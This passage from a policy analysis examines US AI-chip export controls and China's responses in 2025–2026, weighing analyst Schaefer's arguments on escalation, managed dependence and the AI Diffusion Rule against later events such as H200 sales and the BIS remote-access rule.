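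Schaefer said in May that she could not see China escalating on its own, at least in the near future. The events of October 2025 support her prediction only if escalating means moving first. If it also includes replying with a much larger step than the original, China escalated. Who moved first also depends on where one starts counting, because Washington reportedly imposed the EDA restrictions in reply to China's mineral controls, which Beijing regarded as a reply to US tariffs.

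The other half of the model, that China eases off when the US does, matched events well that autumn. Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of October, and Beijing suspended both the new controls and most of the December 2024 ban. *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* (Chu, 2026) reports that the White House announced China would "effectively eliminate" its rare earth controls. Beijing in fact kept the licensing system and the power to bring back the suspended rules. Trivium China's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching*, a 2026 podcast without Schaefer, describes the rule on foreign companies as a "shoe that hasn't dropped yet" and points out that Beijing can see from licence applications who depends on which materials.

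### Beijing's conduct in 2026

During the truce, Beijing strengthened its ability to retaliate. Reuters' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs* (2026) reported in February that China was hiring more export control staff and enforcing the rules nationwide, even though this raised costs for its own companies. Small magnets are in so many everyday products that makers of pill boxes and printed billboards were asking MOFCOM whether they needed licences.

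China also used its controls against other countries. In February it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese companies. In April it put seven EU organisations on its export control list. In a Trivium newsletter that spring, Yin wrote that Beijing was going "on the front foot" to protect its industry. Schaefer's model describes Beijing's responses to the US, so these cases do not contradict it, but they show that Beijing no longer uses its controls only to respond to Washington.

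Beijing still mostly waited for a provocation before acting against the US. In June the Pentagon added 65 companies to its list of firms it links to the Chinese military. According to the research firm Kharon, no update of that list since 2021 had led to formal trade measures. This time MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to 10 US companies, and the finance ministry barred 46 defence contractors from government procurement.

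Analysts called the response "calibrated", according to *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026), and much of it resembles the symbolic retaliation that Schaefer described. Contractors such as Lockheed Martin probably sell very little to the Chinese government. But one of the 10 companies was MP Materials, a rare earth producer that Washington supports to reduce its dependence on China. Beijing used to only protest this kind of US step, but this time it answered with a step of its own, which made the consequences for Washington more serious.

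On 9 November, with the truce about to expire, Beijing extended it by two months, AsiaOne reported in *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). A week later, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to AI chips. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole, but Beijing saw it as a major expansion of the controls. Schaefer had noted in July 2025 that Beijing viewed Biden's loophole-closing the same way. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

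Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit went ahead in a friendly mood but left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. On 24 November, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its December 2024 mineral ban, but only until 27 January 2027. The previous suspension had lasted a year, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), so Beijing was keeping the option of reinstating the ban. Still, a strict version of Schaefer's model would have predicted quick retaliation, and Beijing could easily have let the ban return but didn't. The November rule also differs from the trigger she had warned about, because it mainly limits access to American chips and foreign factories rather than the use of Huawei's chips.

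Her claim that Washington fails to learn from Chinese retaliation now looks too strong. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) argued that China's formal sanctions may have helped bring the US into negotiations in May 2025, because American officials and companies could understand them and found the threat credible. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* named fear of Chinese retaliation as one reason Washington will probably not commit fully to strict controls. That fear did not stop the November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council directed.

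## Whether the controls achieve their aims

### What officials wanted

US officials have given several reasons for the controls, and the test of success differs for each. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons. It linked advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who ran the agency, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

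Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set a broader aim three weeks earlier. Sullivan (2022) named computing, including chips and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade, and said that the US must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS used that phrase to explain its new rules at a public briefing on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Sullivan later called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a narrow set of technologies. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* objects that the rules were very broad, because they covered the whole supply chain for AI chips.

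In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defence forum, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period" (Martin, 2023). Nine days later, she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most would have commercial uses (Cyprus Mail, 2023). But it could not sell the most powerful ones, "which would enable China to train their frontier models", the most capable models of their time. Triolo and Schaefer called this the first explicit statement that the controls were partly about slowing the training of such models. The October 2023 rule went further than that aim required, since it also covered gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, as CSET points out.

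In the May 2025 Trivium China interview, Schaefer described the US goal as preventing China from "catching up in AI" and doubted that it was "very well defined". She said neither government had described the relationship it wanted in 10 or 15 years, or how export controls would help bring it about. In her account, China just wanted the old trading relationship to continue, which Washington would no longer accept.

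Schaefer's complaint is a fair criticism of Sullivan's aim. A lead can always be larger, so officials could not conclude from any result that they had done enough. Raimondo's aim is easier to test, and the controls did poorly on that measure. About a year after her statement, DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones, having trained them largely on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. The controls probably limited how many such models China could train and run, since the heads of several Chinese AI companies call chips their main constraint. The military aim is the hardest to judge, because there is little public evidence of what China's armed forces have had to do without.

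### The 2018 turn and the missing exit

Schaefer thinks Washington took its steps in the wrong order. In the July 2025 Trivium China interview, she said that before 2018 Chinese officials repeatedly urged companies to replace US technology, with very little success. The officials wanted Chinese alternatives to Windows, iOS, Android and Oracle's databases. Large companies kept buying American products because that was easier than doing their own research, on which they spent a very small share of their revenue. Schaefer thought the effort would have succeeded, but slowly.

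Schaefer says the US controls on ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, changed that. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop most of its business within weeks. Huawei joined the Entity List in May 2019, so the events Schaefer dates to 2018 were spread over about a year. After that, she says, companies spent much more on research because they had no choice.

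Schaefer also criticised the controls that followed, saying the US "never gave China an off ramp" and kept increasing the pressure until the situation became unsustainable. In her view, Washington could have barred China from getting a few named products and stopped there. It could also have promised to lift the controls if China changed its behaviour in some specified way, though she did not say which behaviour.

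Schaefer would have preferred managed dependence, the policy of selling China weaker US chips so that it stays behind but keeps using US technology. Under her approach, Washington would have withheld only the latest two versions of a few products. She thought this "probably would have been pretty effective" as a first step, and saw the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as an attempt at it. But by then Beijing knew that Washington could stop sales at any time, so China would keep working on its own chips whether or not it could buy Nvidia's.

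The ZTE case is a problem for this argument because the ban had an exit. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its leadership, and Washington lifted the ban in July 2018. If the ban started China's turn to self-sufficiency, it did so despite the exit. But the ban cut ZTE off from all its American suppliers, and the milder controls Schaefer had in mind might have caused less alarm.

The US also began managing China's dependence on its chips earlier than Schaefer suggested. She described the old strategy as keeping all US AI chips from China, but Raimondo had said that Nvidia should keep selling there, and Nvidia legally sold downgraded chips until April 2025. Six years after the ZTE ban, Chinese companies still depended on American chips, though Beijing didn't want them to.

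### The AI Diffusion Rule

Schaefer applies similar reasoning to the rest of the world in her view of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration announced the rule in January 2025 to ease sales to allies and further limit China's access, according to Fortune (2025). It sorted countries into tiers and covered both chips and the weights of closed AI models.

Schaefer told Trivium China that capping other countries' purchases of US chips was "a bad plan" because it needed a complicated bureaucracy and put a heavy burden on US companies. Allies disliked it as much as the chip industry did. Her main objection was that the caps would send customers to China. For example, if Saudi Arabia may buy 50,000 US chips a year but wants 60,000, it will buy the other 10,000 from China, even if they are worse. The US could try to forbid this, but it would then need still more rules and penalties.

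The example assumes that Huawei had 10,000 chips to spare. It probably did not, given the shortage of its chips in China, so at first US companies would have lost few customers because of the caps. Schaefer's objection would have become more serious as Huawei's output grew.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, but BIS formally removed most of it, along with the controls on model weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On the same day, however, BIS introduced its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, with exemptions for many buyers headquartered in the US. A Malaysian data-centre company therefore faces some of the paperwork that Schaefer criticised, while an American company operating there may only need to have its purchases reported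 to BIS.

### Motive and ability

Schaefer said some people in Washington reject the case for managed dependence, arguing that nobody can measure where China would be if the US had never restricted chips. She replied that these people were not in China in 2018 and did not feel the "seismic shift" in the political mood.

She was well placed to notice that shift, but her reply is about 2018, four years before the chip controls. If companies had already decided they could not rely on American suppliers, the October 2022 rule cannot have convinced them of it. Polk made the same point about the dates, apparently to support her.

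Gregory Allen, an AI and chip policy specialist at CSIS, also dates China's turn to self-sufficiency to 2018 but draws a different lesson. If Beijing was already committed, the later controls added little to its motivation, and loosening them would not change its course. Schaefer would probably answer that each new round of controls still added to that motivation. But she also thinks managed dependence now comes too late, which brings her close to Allen, because if China will push for self-sufficiency whatever the US sells it, Washington has less reason to sell.

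Chris McGuire, the former US official who accepted the low estimate of Huawei's output, argues that the controls are holding Huawei back and that Washington should tighten them. On this view, China's ability to make chips matters more than how badly Beijing wants its own, because motivation alone doesn't give China the machines it needs to make them.

The figures for China's chip effort are large, but they don't show when or why it grew. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that Beijing is putting well over $150 billion into chips between 2014 and 2030. That programme began four years before the ZTE ban, so the US controls did not start it, though the timing fits Schaefer's picture of officials pushing while companies held back. Spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, even though overall chip investment fell slightly. Some of the equipment spending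 may have gone on foreign machines, which Chinese chipmakers have good reason to buy before the next ban. Schaefer gave no figures for the rise in companies' research spending, which is central to her argument.

The evidence on what Chinese companies buy is better. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that they are switching to domestic suppliers of older types of chip because they want protection against future controls, the government is telling them to switch, and the Chinese products have improved. China's capacity to make these chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, and is now about half of the global total.

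This growth was in older chips, which the US controls mostly don't cover. China expanded fastest where its factories could still buy foreign machines, and it has struggled to raise production of advanced chips, for which they could not buy them. This supports McGuire's argument, although advanced chips would have been harder to make even without the controls.

Evidence from the AI chip market supports both sides. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of China's $7 billion market in late 2023, according to Cyprus Mail. TrendForce, a research firm cited by CSIS, projects that Chinese suppliers will have half of the market in 2026. Losing access to Nvidia clearly created customers for Huawei and its domestic rivals, as Schaefer would expect. But market share doesn't measure how much computing power the chips provide, and Huawei's total output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

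A 2026 study by the bank Morgan Stanley examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* describes the study second-hand, from a report in the South China Morning Post. Companies working on "chokepoints", meaning technologies for which China depends on foreigners, made up fewer than one in ten new listings in 2022 and about one in five in 2026. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely tied to chips. On a looser definition, the share helping with self-sufficiency rose from 41 to around 60 percent.

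The headline claims more than this study supports. A company that lists shares to develop a chipmaking machine has not yet built one that works, and Chinese regulators influence which companies may list, so the change may partly reflect official preferences. The figures start in 2022, so they cannot show whether 2018 was the turning point. TechRadar's further suggestion that China could now do without US hardware is hard to believe, given how many H200s Chinese buyers ordered in January.

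Triolo and Schaefer wrote in their 2024 paper that the controls were limiting SMIC's ability to expand, and that SMIC was working more closely with Chinese toolmakers as a result. The question for US policy is therefore whether Chinese toolmakers can improve faster than Washington can cut off what they need. The AI Action Plan proposed new controls on subsystems, the parts that go into chipmaking machines. Schaefer took this as an attempt to stop China from building its own machines, and guessed that the new controls would cover things like precision lasers and measuring tools.

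Such controls need allies' help, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines. Schaefer noted that Biden had mostly tried to persuade allies, whereas the plan relied on threats of tariffs and the foreign direct product rule. She thought pressure would work up to a point, but that too much could make the whole system collapse. The controls also cost American toolmakers money. Asia Society cites a New York Fed study from April 2024 which found "significant costs" for the companies whose technology the controls protect. Lost sales leave them with less money for research, and Washington needs their technology to stay ahead.

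### US policy at the end of 2026

In the July 2025 interview, Polk pointed out that if Washington wanted China dependent on American technology, it might end up selling China better and better chips. Schaefer thought Trump might roll back older controls, though she expected an outcry from both parties. That December, Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, which the 2022 and 2023 rules had both barred.

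The US side of the arrangement was generous. Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). It does charge a 25 percent tariff as the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A committee report on the approvals singled out four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. That is hard to reconcile with the reasons BIS gave in 2022.

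Beijing let in very few of the chips. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing began admitting some case by case. Each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

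The figure for the stock in Hong Kong may be too high. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter ending 25 October. Even at the H20's price of about $12,000, that would pay for only 200,000 chips, and the H200 is more powerful. Either the stock is smaller than reported, or much of it is missing from Nvidia's sales figure.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 decision for months, had resigned as chief executive the week before. The US licensing policy apparently still stands, but no chips are being shipped under it.

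The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access in the same week. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes while keeping sensitive technology from threatening US security. This is close to what Raimondo said in 2023, and it doesn't indicate how far behind China should be.

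The rule applies when a data centre provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. An H200 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is around 760 H200s. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, which stops a provider from avoiding the limit by splitting a customer's chips across several sites. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later switches to Chinese ones.

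Managed dependence works only if the seller is reliable and the buyer is willing to depend on it. Chinese companies are willing, judging by their orders, but Beijing is not. Schaefer expected this, arguing that years of US pressure had taught Beijing not to trust American supply, but the effect of that pressure is hard to separate from that of a Chinese industrial policy dating back to 2014. The US has not been a reliable seller either, since it banned the H20 and then allowed it again within months. Chinese buyers now face obstacles from both governments. Beijing wants most of their H200s to stay abroad, and Washington may require a licence for the overseas data centres that would run them.
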